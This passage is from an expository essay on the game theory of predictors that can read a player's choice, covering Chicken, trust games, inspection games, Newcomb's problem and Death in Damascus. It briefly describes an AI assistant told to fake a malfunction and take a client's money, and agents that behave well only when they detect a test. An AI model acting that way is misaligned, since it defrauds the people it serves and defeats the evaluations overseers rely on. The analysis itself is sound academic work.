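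This fits the case of the unsuspected Omega in Chicken. In the commitment game too, a player who didn't suspect that Omega could look would choose left, and Omega would still get 2, but this doesn't help an Omega whose abilities are well known.

In some games, Omega can't escape the harm even when expectations happen to favor it. Young and Belmonte describe one in which Omega tries to match the player's choice between two options. If Omega succeeds, it gets 4 and the player gets −1. If it fails, it gets 0 and the player gets 2. The player may also refuse to play, in which case both get 0.

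If Omega doesn't look, each side chooses between the two options at random. Omega's expected payoff is 2 and the player's is 0.5, so she is willing to take part. If Omega always looked, it would match her choice every time, so she would stay out and both would get nothing.

If Omega can choose to look at a fixed price *c* below 2, the result is intermediate. If the player always took part, a look would be worth 2 to Omega, so it would look every time and she would stay out. In equilibrium, Omega looks a third of the time, which makes her indifferent between playing and staying out. She plays with probability *c*/2, just often enough for a look to be worth its price. Omega's expected payoff is *c*. At a price of 1, it loses half of what it would get without the power to look, and at a price of 0.1, it loses 95 percent.

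Young and Belmonte show that the power to look can still benefit Omega if the price rises with the chance of seeing the player's choice. Omega may then find it worthwhile to buy only a small chance, one too small to deter her from playing. But as that chance gets cheaper, Omega buys more of it, and beyond a certain point she begins to stay away. If the price is low and fixed, Omega doesn't have this intermediate option. It would do better to give up the power, provided the player could tell that it had.

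## Must the player see that Omega has not looked?

Suppose that before the player chooses her move in Chicken, she sees Omega decide whether to look, and Omega can't change its mind afterwards. If it decides to look, she knows that it will make the best reply to her move, so she goes straight, and Omega swerves and gets −1. If it decides not to look, they play ordinary Chicken, and Omega gets 1, −0.1 or −1, depending on which of the three equilibria they reach.

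Openly refusing to look is therefore never worse for Omega than openly looking, and it may be much better. This holds even if the drivers fail to reach an equilibrium, because an Omega that can't see the player's move can still swerve, and swerving never gives it less than −1.

A secret refusal to look has no such benefit. The player has to guess whether Omega will look, and her guess doesn't depend on what Omega privately decides, so refusing in secret can't make her more likely to swerve. If looking has no downside, refusing only deprives Omega of information. The timing doesn't matter either, since she can't see the refusal whether it happens a year or a second before the game.

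### Is a promise enough?

Omega could just tell the player that it won't look. If looking has no downside for Omega and leaves no trace, she has some reason to doubt this, because even a small chance that she will go straight gives Omega a motive to look.

Morgan and Várdy describe the same difficulty in sport. A long jumper who goes second can find out how far his rival jumped. The distance depends partly on luck, so it tells him something new even if he knew how hard his rival would try. He might be better off if his rival believed he wouldn't check, since this would reduce the advantage of jumping first. But he can't credibly promise not to check, because once the first jump is over he will want to know.

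Omega may be better placed than the long jumper, because in many of the puzzles it is perfectly honest. If being honest means always keeping its word, then saying "I won't look" is as good as smashing its brain scanner in front of the player. If it only means reporting its present intentions truthfully, Omega could still change its mind later. Newcomb's problem doesn't settle which kind of honesty Omega has, because there Omega only describes what it has already done and the rule it followed.

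### Giving up the power to look

An open refusal to look is what Schelling called a "strategic move" in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, list several kinds, including giving up options, lowering one's own payoffs in some outcomes and avoiding information. They credit Schelling with stressing early on that the other side has to see the move.

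If Omega were an ordinary friend in the game of the concert and the football match, the player could get her way by calling him to say that she is already at the concert hall and won't leave. This won't work if he has told her that his phone will be off all day, because she knows he won't get the message. But if his battery has died without her knowing, she will leave the message and wait at the concert while he sits alone at the match.

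If he switches off his phone, though, they have to guess where to meet, so he may not get to the match with her. To be sure of getting his way, he would have to call first. Similarly, an Omega that openly gives up looking takes away the player's guaranteed win at Chicken without gaining one of its own. If it openly committed to going straight, it would get 1 against any sensible player, whether or not it could read her mind.

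### Knowing only the odds

Sometimes the player only needs to know how likely Omega is to look, and doesn't have to see it refuse. *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) gives an example in which two firms sell the same product. Here the player runs the firm that moves first and Omega runs the other. Omega's payoff comes first in each cell.

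| | Player makes a normal amount | Player makes a large amount |
|---|---|---|
| Omega makes a normal amount | 6, 6 | 1, 4 |
| Omega makes a small amount | 4, 10 | 2, 7 |

Whatever amount Omega makes, the player does better by making a normal amount herself. If Omega can't look, it expects her to do that and makes a normal amount too, so each gets 6. If Omega is sure to look, she makes a large amount, because Omega will then cut its own output to get 2 instead of 1, and she gets 7.

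Now suppose that looking is free and that a lottery outside Omega's control decides whether it looks. The player knows the lottery's odds but not its result.

| Chance that Omega looks | What the player does | Omega's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Makes a normal amount | 6 |
| Between 2/3 and 3/4 | Makes a normal amount one time in three | About 3.1 to 3.2 |
| Above 3/4 | Makes a large amount | 2 |

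If Omega looks half the time, making a large amount would give the player 7 when it looks and 4 when it doesn't, or 5.5 on average. She does better to make a normal amount and get 6. Omega could use its power in half of its games and lose nothing, as long as she knew the odds. It wouldn't gain anything either, because it would only see what it expected. But once the chance of looking passes 2/3, Omega's payoff falls by almost half.

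In Chicken, the threshold is 9/11, as before. In both games, Omega must be unable to secretly override the lottery, or the player must again guess what Omega chose.

### What a small cost or a small error can do

Economists have mostly studied this from the leader's side, asking whether moving first is still an advantage if the follower sees the leader's move imperfectly or has to pay to see it. Bagwell (1995) found in *Commitment and observability in games* that even slight errors in what the follower sees can eliminate the advantage.

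The example of the two firms shows why. Suppose Omega's readings are right 99 percent of the time, and it is certain that the player will make a large amount. If a reading indicates a normal amount, Omega will treat it as an error and make a small amount anyway. But then the player can get 10 instead of 7 by making a normal amount, so Omega's certainty was misplaced and this is not an equilibrium. The only equilibrium in which neither side acts at random is the one where both make a normal amount, as if Omega couldn't look.

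Felix Várdy showed in 2004 that a small fee for looking has the same effect, because a follower who is certain of the leader's move won't pay to check it.

The leader can recover her advantage by being slightly unpredictable. Suppose looking costs Omega 0.1. The player makes a large amount 95 percent of the time and a normal amount otherwise, while Omega looks three times in four and makes a small amount when it doesn't look. These strategies are an equilibrium:

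- When she makes a normal amount, looking raises Omega's payoff from 4 to 6. This happens in 5 percent of games, so a look is worth 0.1 on average, which is what it costs.
- A large amount always gives her 7. A normal amount gives her 6 when Omega looks and 10 when it doesn't, which also averages 7.

The player keeps everything she would have gained as leader, and Omega gets only 2.1. The equilibrium in which each side gets 6 also exists, so the theory allows either result. If Omega openly refused to look, it would be sure to get 6, because the game without looking has only one equilibrium.

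Unpredictability doesn't help every leader. A leader is willing to randomize between two moves only if she is indifferent between them, and in Morgan and Várdy's contests a single level of effort is always best for her.

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer doubt that the leader's advantage is as fragile in practice as these results suggest. The results hold only if the follower has no doubt about a move it hasn't seen. Real followers are usually a little unsure whether the leader is rational or what she wants, so they have a reason to look. The leader then has a reason to influence what they see.

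Their criticism also applies to Chicken if Omega is slightly fallible. Imagine an Omega that always looks, is right 99 percent of the time and may disregard what it sees. If it is certain that the player will swerve, it will dismiss any reading that she is going straight and go straight itself. She should then swerve, so this Omega can win even though it always looks. A perfect Omega can't do this, because its readings are never wrong. However, the fallible Omega has to be almost certain beforehand that she will swerve. If it starts out thinking there is more than about a 1 in 900 chance that she will go straight, a reading that she will do so raises the chance above 10 percent, and Omega should swerve.

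### Spying in secret

Omega might also pretend to give up its power and keep looking in secret, which is close to what economists call espionage. In the published version of their paper on the subject, Solan and Yariv work out every combination of payoffs that can result in equilibrium when one of two players can spy on the other.

Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) note that people who might be spied on tend to obscure their plans. In their model, a spy and a target interact repeatedly. If the spy acts boldly on what it has learned, the target finds out that the spy was listening. If the spy holds back, the target becomes less suspicious and more likely to send truthful messages, which makes bold action more tempting later.

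In repeated games of Chicken, an Omega that only pretended to have stopped looking could not swerve every time the player went straight, because she would soon suspect that it was still reading her mind. To keep up the pretence, it would sometimes have to ignore what it saw and crash.

### Experiments on looking and refusing to look

Experiments suggest that people usually look when looking costs little. Morgan and Várdy tested games in which the follower had to pay to see the leader's move. According to Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, leaders kept their advantage when the cost was low and lost it when the cost was high. They also describe an experiment by Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller in which followers saw a slightly unreliable signal of the leader's move. Followers tended to treat the signal as accurate, and leaders took advantage of this. A player who knew these results would have good reason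 to doubt a mere promise not to look.

Poulsen and Roos tested whether people would openly refuse to look if they could. In their version of the number game, player A makes a demand first, and then player B, who is in Omega's position, makes one. As before, both get nothing if the total is too high, which here means more than 100 points.

If B sees A's demand and cares only about points, B will take whatever is left, so A should demand 99 or 100. Poulsen and Roos expected people to settle on 50 each if B had openly refused to look.

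They recruited 254 people at the University of Copenhagen in 2006 and assigned them to four versions of the game. Each person stayed in the role of A or B for 15 rounds, with a random partner in each round. In three versions, B could choose whether to see the demand, and the software made that choice binding. In the fourth, B always saw it.

| B's choice about looking | How often B refused | B's average points after refusing | B's average points after looking |
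|---|---|---|---|
| Made before A's demand, and A saw it | 70.7% | 46.3 | 31.2 |
| Made before A's demand, but A didn't see it | 18.2% | 21.4 | 33.7 |
| Made after A's demand | 11.2% | 25.9 | 34.6 |
| No choice, B always looked | – | – | 34.6 |

Bs who refused to look earned much more than those who looked when A could see the refusal, and much less when A couldn't. In the two versions with a hidden choice, A demanded about 60 points on average and a B who hadn't looked usually demanded about 49, so the total was often too high. Participants chose whether to look, so the averages may partly reflect differences between those who refused and those who didn't. But the contrast between open and hidden refusal is large and matches the theory's prediction.

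People took time to learn that they benefited from openly refusing to look. Fewer than 40 percent of B players did so in the first round, compared with more than 85 percent towards the end. When the choice was hidden, most people looked from the start, which was the right decision. *Learning to Make Strategic Moves* (Poulsen 2007), an earlier account of the same experiment, suggests that people arrived with a general belief that information is good and had to unlearn it.

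The A players didn't seem to resent it when B openly refused to look. They demanded exactly 50 in 343 of the 382 cases and more than 50 in only five. The refusal didn't lower their average earnings, which were 46.1 points when B refused and 45.9 when B looked. They made larger demands when B looked, but B often punished these by demanding so much that both got nothing. The two sides reached agreement 93 percent of the time when B refused and 76 percent when B looked.

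An Omega that always makes its best response wouldn't punish anyone. If a player demanded 99, it would take the remaining point. The experiment therefore probably understates how much Omega would gain by openly refusing to look.

B players who chose to look, and whose partners knew it, also earned less than those who had no choice, averaging 31.2 points compared with 34.6. Poulsen thinks A may have taken the choice to look as a sign that B would accept whatever was left. The evidence for this is weak, because A's average demand rose only from 60.2 to 63.3, a difference Poulsen and Roos found was not statistically significant. If he is right, though, an Omega that openly chose to look could do worse than one that couldn't help knowing.

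The results are harder to apply to Chicken. In the experiment, an even split was both fair and an equilibrium, so people who couldn't see each other's demands knew what to aim for. In Chicken, the fair outcome, in which both drivers swerve, isn't an equilibrium. Omega's refusal to look would put the drivers in equal positions, but they still wouldn't know which of them should give way.

In more complicated games, people may also be slower to see the value of refusing. Poulsen and Roos compare their results with an experiment in which two firms chose when to set their output. Acting early was always the better choice, yet many participants waited to see what the other firm did, and the number who waited fell very slowly.

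## In which games does the power to look help, and whom?

In Chicken, Omega gains by openly refusing to read the player's mind, because a player can exploit a mind-reader. In other games, the player is worse off when Omega can't read her mind, because Omega then has no reason to trust her. Kovařík and colleagues work through a numerical example of such a game.

### A deal that needs trust

In their story, Alice has $100,000 in an account that pays no interest, and a company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage it. If the assistant is honest, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. But Bobble may have told the assistant to fake a malfunction and send Bobble all $150,000.

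Here Omega takes Alice's place, and the player runs the company. The payoffs below are in thousands of dollars, with Omega's first, and *c* is the cost of looking.

| | Player is honest | Player cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Omega trusts her without looking | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Omega walks away without looking | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Omega looks | 25 − *c*, 25 | −*c*, 0 |

When Omega can't look, it should trust the player only if the chance that she cheats is 20 percent or less. But she does better by cheating if there is any chance that Omega will trust her. So in every equilibrium Omega walks away, and neither side gains anything.

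Now suppose Omega can pay $7,000 to look, the same amount Alice would pay a programmer to test the assistant in isolation. The player doesn't know whether Omega has looked. If Omega looked every time, the player would always be honest, and Omega would gain $18,000 and the player $25,000. Omega could then save $7,000 by trusting the player without looking, but if it did, she would cheat.

There is an equilibrium in which both sides mix:

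- A look helps Omega only when the player is cheating, and it then saves $100,000. If she cheats with probability *d*, a look is worth *d* × $100,000, which equals the cost of $7,000 when *d* is 7 percent.
- An honest player gets $25,000 whether or not Omega looks. A cheat gets $150,000 if Omega trusts her blindly and nothing if it looks. These are equal on average when Omega trusts blindly 1/6 of the time and looks the other 5/6.

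Omega then gains an average of $16,250 (0.93 × $25,000 − $7,000), and the player gains $25,000. She gets away with the money about once in 86 games.

The failed deal is also still an equilibrium. If the player cheats at least 72 percent of the time, Omega would find an honest player too rarely for a look to be worth $7,000, so it walks away without looking. The power to look makes the deal possible, but the deal happens only if both sides expect it to.

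An Omega that always knows does better than this. The player gets $25,000 if she is honest and nothing if she cheats, so she is honest, and Omega gains $25,000 too. This works only if she knows that Omega foresees her choice. If she took Omega for an ordinary investor who might trust her, she would try to cheat, and Omega would foresee it and refuse to invest. In Chicken, by contrast, Omega does best when nobody suspects its power.

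Openness can also help Omega. If the player could see Omega commit to looking, she would certainly be honest, and Omega would gain $18,000, $1,750 more than in the mixed equilibrium. If she saw it give up the power to look, there would be no deal.

### Does cheaper looking mean more looking?

One might expect Omega to look more often as looking gets cheaper. In the cooperative equilibrium, it doesn't:

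| Cost of looking | How often the player cheats | How often Omega looks | Omega's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.1% | 5/6 | $24,875 |
| $1,000 | 1% | 5/6 | $23,750 |
| $7,000 | 7% | 5/6 | $16,250 |
| $15,000 | 15% | 5/6 | $6,250 |
| Over $20,000 | No deal | Never | $0 |

As in Chicken, a lower cost changes how the player behaves but not how often Omega looks, except that the rate of looking jumps from zero to 5/6 when the cost falls below $20,000. Here a lower cost makes the player more honest.

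The player gains $25,000 as long as looking costs between zero and $20,000. If looking cost $30,000, she would have good reason to make it cheaper, which is why Bobble shares some of the assistant's code with Alice. Once the cost was below $20,000, she would have no reason to reduce it further. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* adds that even a generous subsidy probably wouldn't make looking free in practice, because the person checking would be tempted to do less and keep some of the money.

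The same pattern appears in the inspection game, a standard model of law enforcement. Citizens decide whether to commit a crime, and inspectors decide whether to pay for an inspection. In equilibrium, the crime rate is the cost of an inspection divided by the reward for catching a criminal, and the inspection rate is the gain from crime divided by the penalty. Cheaper inspections therefore reduce crime without making inspections more common, while harsher penalties make inspections rarer and don't change the crime rate.

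This second result has long seemed paradoxical. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) argues that it depends on everyone having reached equilibrium. In its model, people copy others who are doing better. In very large populations, crime and inspection rise and fall in cycles around the equilibrium. In smaller ones, chance eventually eliminates one of the behaviours, and a high penalty makes crime the more likely one to disappear. If Omega dealt with a community of players who learned by imitation, they might therefore cheat more or less often than the equilibrium rate of 7 percent.

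### When can both sides gain?

Kovařík and colleagues prove that looking can help both sides in a class of games they call *generalised trust games*. In these games, if the player openly committed to her best single move and Omega then made its best response, both sides would do strictly better than in any Nash equilibrium of the game. In the game above, she would commit to honesty, and each side would get $25,000 instead of nothing.

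The theorem also requires that if two of Omega's responses to the same move are equally good for Omega, they are equally good for the player. Under these conditions, whenever looking reduces Omega's payoff by a small enough amount, there is an equilibrium in which Omega sometimes looks and both sides do strictly better than in any equilibrium of the original game.

The proof builds the same kind of mixture as the example. The player usually makes the move she would have committed herself to, but sometimes gives in to a temptation to do something else. Such a temptation must exist, because otherwise the good outcome would already have been an equilibrium. Omega sometimes looks, and when it doesn't, it responds as if she had resisted. As looking reduces Omega's payoff by less, she gives in less often, and the payoffs approach those of open commitment.

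An Omega that always knows the player's choice reaches that outcome directly, because the player knows it will respond to whatever she does. So in every generalised trust game, both sides do better if Omega always knows than if it has no power to look.

Chicken isn't a generalised trust game, because the player's commitment to going straight leaves Omega worse off than it would be in the equilibrium where she swerves. In the commitment game described earlier, the power to look also helps the player and hurts Omega. Kovařík and colleagues show that deciding whether looking can help both sides is co-NP-hard in general, so a fast method that worked in every case would also quickly solve a large family of notoriously difficult problems. But if Omega gives up little to look and the payoffs contain no special coincidences, finding all the equilibria is easy.

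Looking can also help when the two sides trust each other but might fail to coordinate. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, while either can catch a hare alone. If each expects the other to hunt hares, both will, although they would prefer to share a stag. A player who knows that Omega always foresees her choice can go after the stag, because Omega will join her. If looking is optional and lowers Omega's payoff, they can still both end up hunting hares, because an Omega that is sure she is hunting hares won't look.

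Kovařík and colleagues write with AI agents in mind, because a company can let someone else run its agent's code, while a person can't share her mind that way. They list several practical obstacles. The company might supply fake code, change the code after the test, or refuse to share it because it contains trade secrets. An agent that could tell a test from the real thing could also behave well only when tested, and this may become harder to prevent as agents become more capable.

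Their model also assumes, as stories about Omega usually do, that looking is perfectly reliable and that only one side can do it. And because the model requires Omega to make its best response after looking, Omega can't threaten to walk away from an honest player unless she gives it a larger share, though a being with its powers might well try that.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man whose car has broken down in the desert at night. A stranger could drive him home, and the man promises a large reward when they get there. But the man never does anything he believes will be worse for him, and he can't lie convincingly. He knows that once he is home, he will have no reason to pay. The stranger can see this and leaves him there.

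In the version in Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an entry on an online reference site, the traveller is dying of thirst. A selfish driver who is very good at reading faces asks the traveller whether she will pay $1,000 from a cash machine when they reach town. *Parfit's Hitchhiker* contrasts this driver, whose motives are understandable, with Omega and its strange experiments.

This is a trust game. The driver can trust the traveller and take her to town, or drive off. She can be honest and pay the driver $1,000, or cheat and pay nothing. Suppose the rescue is worth $1,000,000 to her and the trip costs the driver $100 in time and petrol. If the driver might rescue her without looking, she has to weigh the $1,000 she would save by cheating against the risk that the driver looks and leaves her to die. She is indifferent between paying and cheating when the driver looks at one traveller in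 a thousand. If studying a face properly takes $1 worth of effort, in equilibrium 1 percent of travellers plan to cheat and the driver makes $890 a trip.

This calculation assumes that the traveller decides in the desert what she will do in town and can't reconsider. Bobble is in that position because it has to give the assistant its instructions before Alice's programmer examines the code. The traveller, however, can choose again after the rescue. According to Arbital, both causal and evidential decision theorists die in the desert. Once in town, the causal theorist would refuse to pay because paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened. The evidential theorist would refuse because she could already see that she was in town, so paying would bring no further good news. The driver also loses the payment that a trustworthy traveller would have made.

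*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) recommends paying the driver, because its theory tells people to act as they would have committed themselves to act beforehand. The paper treats paying as exactly equivalent to leaving the $1,000 behind in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent and the million is in plain view. Yet some philosophers would pay the driver and take both boxes. The paper suggests this may be because refusing to pay betrays someone who saved your life, whereas taking both boxes only outwits a predictor.

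In the transparent version, the player can be the one harmed by looking. An evidential theorist who saw the million would take both boxes, and the predictor would foresee this and leave the large box empty. She would therefore pay for a blindfold, because if she couldn't see into the large box, she would take it alone and get the million. *Functional Decision Theory* treats this as a defect of evidential decision theory, since a rational person shouldn't expect to be harmed by information. That principle is less convincing as a general rule, because in Chicken the player who looks is harmed by how the other side responds.

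Being easy to read can also be an advantage. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, observes that a blush may embarrass someone by exposing a lie, but that being known as a blusher is very useful when other people need to trust you. He uses this idea to explain why people might have a conscience, which makes them worth trusting by binding them to do things that will later seem unattractive, like paying the driver.

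### Newcomb's problem as a trust game

Kovařík and colleagues suggest that Newcomb's problem can be seen as a trust game too. Filling the opaque box is like trusting the player, and taking both boxes is like cheating. To make this a proper game, we have to decide what Omega wants. Suppose it gains by giving the million to a one-boxer, loses by giving it to a two-boxer, and neither gains nor loses by leaving the box empty.

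If Omega couldn't look, the player would take both boxes and Omega would leave the opaque one empty. If Omega always knew her choice and she reasoned evidentially, she would take one box, and she and Omega would both do better. If Omega could choose whether to look, and looking slightly reduced its payoff, there would be an equilibrium in which it looked at only one player in a thousand and filled the box for everyone else. At that rate, an evidential theorist is indifferent between taking one box and taking two.

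Such an Omega would have a misleading record. It would be right about every one-boxer and wrong about 999 of every 1,000 two-boxers, but it would seem very accurate overall because few people would take both boxes. A causal theorist who couldn't commit herself in advance would still take both boxes, and an Omega that expected this would leave the opaque box empty.

The result also depends on the interests we have given Omega. In the version that Brams considered, foreknowledge helps the player at Omega's expense, so it isn't a trust game.

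### When one side's gain is the other's loss

In a *zero-sum game*, one side wins whatever the other loses. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of a guessing game in which the player and Omega each choose a whole number from 1 to *N*. The player pays Omega $1 if the numbers match, and otherwise Omega pays her $1.

If there are ten numbers and Omega can't look, both sides should choose at random. Omega then matches the player's number one time in ten and loses 80 cents a game on average. If it looks, it wins $1 every time, so a look is worth $1.80. If looking costs 50 cents, Omega still gains 50 cents a game, and the player loses $1 every time.

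In the guessing game, Omega can look every time, even though looking costs something. All ten numbers are equally bad for the player if Omega looks, so she may as well keep choosing at random, and Omega still needs to look. In the trust game, a player who is sure that Omega will look has a single best move, and once Omega knows that move, it has no reason to look.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that in any zero-sum game, the power to look never hurts Omega in equilibrium and never helps the player, whatever looking costs. Omega can always go back to the strategy that protected it before. When it does look, anything it gains before paying the cost comes from the player.

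An Omega that always knows is just as safe. It wins the guessing game every time, and the player gains nothing from knowing that it foresees her choice. Unlike Chicken, this game has no outcome that both sides want to avoid, so she can't make giving way Omega's best response. Her only defence is to refuse to play, if the rules allow it.

### A password that Omega can read

The power to look can also harm both sides. In another example from Kovařík and colleagues, Omega proposes a joint business to the player. If she accepts, the business succeeds and each gets 100. She puts her share into an account protected by a four-letter password, one of 456,976 possibilities. Omega can leave the account alone or try one password. If it guesses correctly, it gets 200 in total and she gets −10. If it guesses wrongly, it goes to prison and gets −999.

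If Omega can't look, it would be foolish to guess the password, so she can safely accept. If it can look, it can read the password in her mind and take the money. It will do this once she has accepted, provided that looking costs less than the extra 100 it would gain from the theft. She expects this and refuses, so both lose a deal worth 100 each.

The result is slightly less bad if Omega has to decide whether to look before it knows whether she will accept. If looking reduces Omega's payoff by 10, there is an equilibrium in which she accepts one proposal in ten and Omega looks ten times in eleven. Omega then gets 10 on average, and she gets nothing. As the reduction gets smaller, she accepts less often and Omega's payoff falls towards zero.

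Omega could save the deal by openly giving up its power to look. An Omega that always knows can't do this, because it knows the password as soon as she has chosen it. She will therefore refuse the deal, and each side gets nothing. The problem is that Omega learns the password itself. If it could learn only how likely she was to choose each password, the deal could still work.

### When looking should be expensive, but not too expensive

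A player who looks gives up some payoff to do so. In the trust game, both players need that loss to be small enough for looking to be worthwhile, while in the password game they need it to be too large. Kovařík and colleagues combine the two into a game where both players do best when the loss is somewhere in between.

Omega first decides whether to deal with the player. If it does, she can choose the joint business with the password, choose a guessing game, or refuse to take part, which gives her nothing. The guessing game has so many numbers that Omega is almost certain to lose 150 to her unless it looks, in which case it wins 150 from her. The payoffs are roughly as follows, counting a stolen password as 0 for her, although it really leaves her slightly worse off.

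| | Player chooses the business | Player chooses the guessing game |
|---|---|---|
| Omega trusts her without looking | 100, 100 | −150, 150 |
| Omega looks | 200 − *c*, 0 | 150 − *c*, −150 |
| Omega walks away without looking | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Omega can't look, the player prefers the guessing game, so Omega walks away and both get nothing. If looking is free, Omega would beat her at the guessing game and steal her money in the business, so she refuses and both again get nothing.

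Now suppose looking costs 101, slightly more than the 100 that Omega would gain by stealing but much less than the 300 that a look is worth in the guessing game. Omega would then pay to avoid being cheated, but not to rob an honest partner. In one equilibrium, the player chooses the business 199 times in 200 and the guessing game once, while Omega looks a quarter of the time and otherwise trusts her. Omega gets almost 99 on average and she gets 75. When Omega looks, it usually finds that she has chosen the business, and it steals the money anyway because it has already paid for the password.

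In the guessing game, the player would do better if she lost more when Omega looked. If she lost 350 instead of 150, Omega would need to look only an eighth of the time to deter her. It would then rob her half as often, and her average payoff would rise to 87.5.

With the payoffs in the table, this kind of deal works when looking costs between 100 and 180. Below that range, the player has to worry that Omega will read her password. Above it, looking costs too much for Omega to use it as protection. An Omega that always knows is like one that looks every time for free, so the player refuses to deal with it. Both the player and Omega would be better off if each look cost Omega a substantial amount.

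## What if the player decides by chance?

So far, we have assumed that when Omega looks, it learns the player's actual move, even if that move depends on a coin toss. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* studies a weaker power, where Omega learns only the odds of each move and makes its best response to them. This could happen with an AI agent if someone could read its code but not predict the random numbers it will use.

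Suppose the player in a game of rock-paper-scissors lets a machine pick a move, with equal odds for each. If Omega can foresee the actual move, it knows, for example, that the machine will pick rock this time, so it plays paper and wins. If Omega knows only the odds, that knowledge doesn't help it choose a winning move.

However, the machine must pick its move after Omega has examined it. Suppose the player instead has three machines, one for each move, and chooses one at random before Omega examines it. Omega will then find a machine that is certain to play, say, rock, so knowing the machine's odds is enough to predict its move.

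An Omega that predicts by simulating the player would probably learn only the odds of each choice, because the copy's coin might land differently from the player's. An Omega with direct foreknowledge would normally know the choice itself. If an omniscient being knows every truth, it would know how the coin will land unless there is no truth about that yet. Leslie (1991) describes a predictor that clearly foresees the choice itself. It has been right all 20,000 times the chooser has faced Newcomb's boxes, even though he often decided at the last moment and as randomly as he could.

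Some choices only seem random to the person making them. Neal gives the example of taking one box if the digits of your phone number add up to an even number. You probably don't know the answer until you do the sum, but a good simulation of you would do the same sum.

### Tossing a coin in Newcomb's problem

The post *Cheating Omega* proposes a way to win, on average, a few hundred dollars more from Newcomb's Omega than by simply taking one box. The player commits in advance to tossing two quantum coins, whose results nobody can predict. She will take both boxes if both coins land tails, and one box otherwise. Omega can see that she is 75 percent likely to take one box, so it predicts that she will and fills the opaque box. She gets $1,000,000 three times in four and $1,001,000 the rest of the time, for an average of $1,000,250. She can raise that average to almost $1,000,500 by bringing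 the chance of two-boxing closer to half.

This works only if she is committed to following the coins. Once she has settled on these odds, she can infer that the opaque box is full, and she may be tempted to ignore the coins and take both boxes. But if she would give in to that temptation, her chance of one-boxing was never 75 percent, and Omega will have left the box empty.

Nozick had already blocked this plan in a note to his 1969 essay, where he says that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the player to randomise consciously. Neal finds this rule unmotivated, and compares it to a rule that the player forfeits the million if she uses logarithms while deliberating. But without some such rule, Omega is wrong about this player a quarter of the time, so it is no longer a perfect predictor.

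One commenter on *Cheating Omega* suggested filling the box only for players who are certain to take one box. The post's author objected that nobody can be certain of that, because the player might die before choosing. The commenter then lowered the requirement to 99.95 percent.

Neal mentions a gentler rule from Aaronson, under which Omega fills the box with the same probability that the player will take one box. The rules treat the two-coin plan very differently:

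| What Omega does | Average payoff from the two-coin plan |
|---|---|
| Foresees how the coins will land | $750,250 |
| Reads the odds and acts on the likelier choice | $1,000,250 |
| Reads the odds and fills the box with matching probability | $750,250 |
| Leaves the box empty for anyone who randomises | $250 |

Someone who simply takes one box gets $1,000,000 in every row, so the coins help only against an Omega that acts on the likelier choice.

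When Omega matches the player's probabilities, her average payoff is the same as if it had foreseen the coins, although she will sometimes get $1,001,000 and sometimes nothing. The average rises steadily with her chance of one-boxing, so an evidential theorist should make that chance 100 percent, while a causal theorist should still make it zero. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses the same rule to test a learning agent and adds a setting for the predictor's accuracy. The agent consistently found the best probabilities, which meant always taking both boxes when the predictor's accuracy was close to chance.

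Even an Omega that foresaw everything might have trouble with a player who decides by flipping a quantum coin. On the many-worlds interpretation, the coin lands both ways, in separate branches, and Omega has to decide once for both branches whether to put the money in the box. A commenter suggested that Omega could link the money to the coin, so that it would be in the box only in the branches where the player takes one box. The post's author replied that this would settle the contents after the choice, so it would no longer be Newcomb's problem.

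Neal also finds that randomising can be the player's best policy if Omega runs several imperfect simulations of her, though the benefit may be very small. Suppose Omega runs three simulations and follows the majority, and each copy tosses its own coins. If the player plans to take both boxes about one time in 6,000, two copies will almost never both do so, and the box will almost always be full. She gains about eight cents on average.

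### Paying for a coin

In Newcomb's problem, the coins make little difference to the player's payoff. The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised a case in which a coin could save her life, and his 2014 paper "Dicing with Death" presents it as a counterexample to causal decision theory.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) describes a version in which the player can buy a truly random coin for $1. Death tells her that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already predicted whether she will be in Damascus or Aleppo and will wait for her there. If she is in the other city, she survives, which she values at $1,000. Death predicts her own decisions perfectly, but he can't predict how the coin will land.

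If she chooses a city herself, she is sure to die. If she buys the coin and follows it, she has a 50 percent chance of surviving. That chance is worth $500, or $499 after paying $1 for the coin, so an evidential theorist will buy it.

A causal theorist treats Death's location as settled. Let *d* be her probability that he is in Damascus. Going to Aleppo is worth *d* × $1,000 and staying in Damascus is worth (1 − *d*) × $1,000. These two values add up to $1,000, so at least one is $500 or more. The coin is worth $499 whatever *d* is, so she never prefers it. Soares and Levinstein find it hard to believe that even a committed causal theorist would turn down the coin if this really happened.

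In *On Dicing with Death*, Lu defends the causal theorist. The more the theorist expects to go to Aleppo, the better Damascus looks to her, and vice versa, so she ends her deliberation evenly divided. The philosopher William Harper wrote that such a person has reasoned herself into being a chance device, and he assumed that Death could predict her odds but not the result. If so, she can already randomize for free and has no reason to buy a coin. Lu adds that even a perfect simulation of her reasoning would only reach the same tie.

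This last point is doubtful. Something in her brain has to break the tie, and it may be predictable even if it seems random to her. Soares and Levinstein call such a tie-breaker a pseudo-random coin and assume that Death can predict it.

A blog post that shares the title of Ahmed's paper, *Dicing with death*, separates the possibilities. With Soares and Levinstein's prices, the average results are:

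| Can Death predict the coin? | Can Death predict how her indecision ends? | Causal theorist | Evidential theorist |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | $500 | $499 |
| Yes | No | $500 | $0 |
| No | Yes | $0 | $499 |
| Yes | Yes | $0 | $0 |

The third row is Ahmed's case. In the first two rows, the comparison seems a little unfair to the evidential theorist, because if she knew that Death couldn't foresee her whims, she could act on a whim too.

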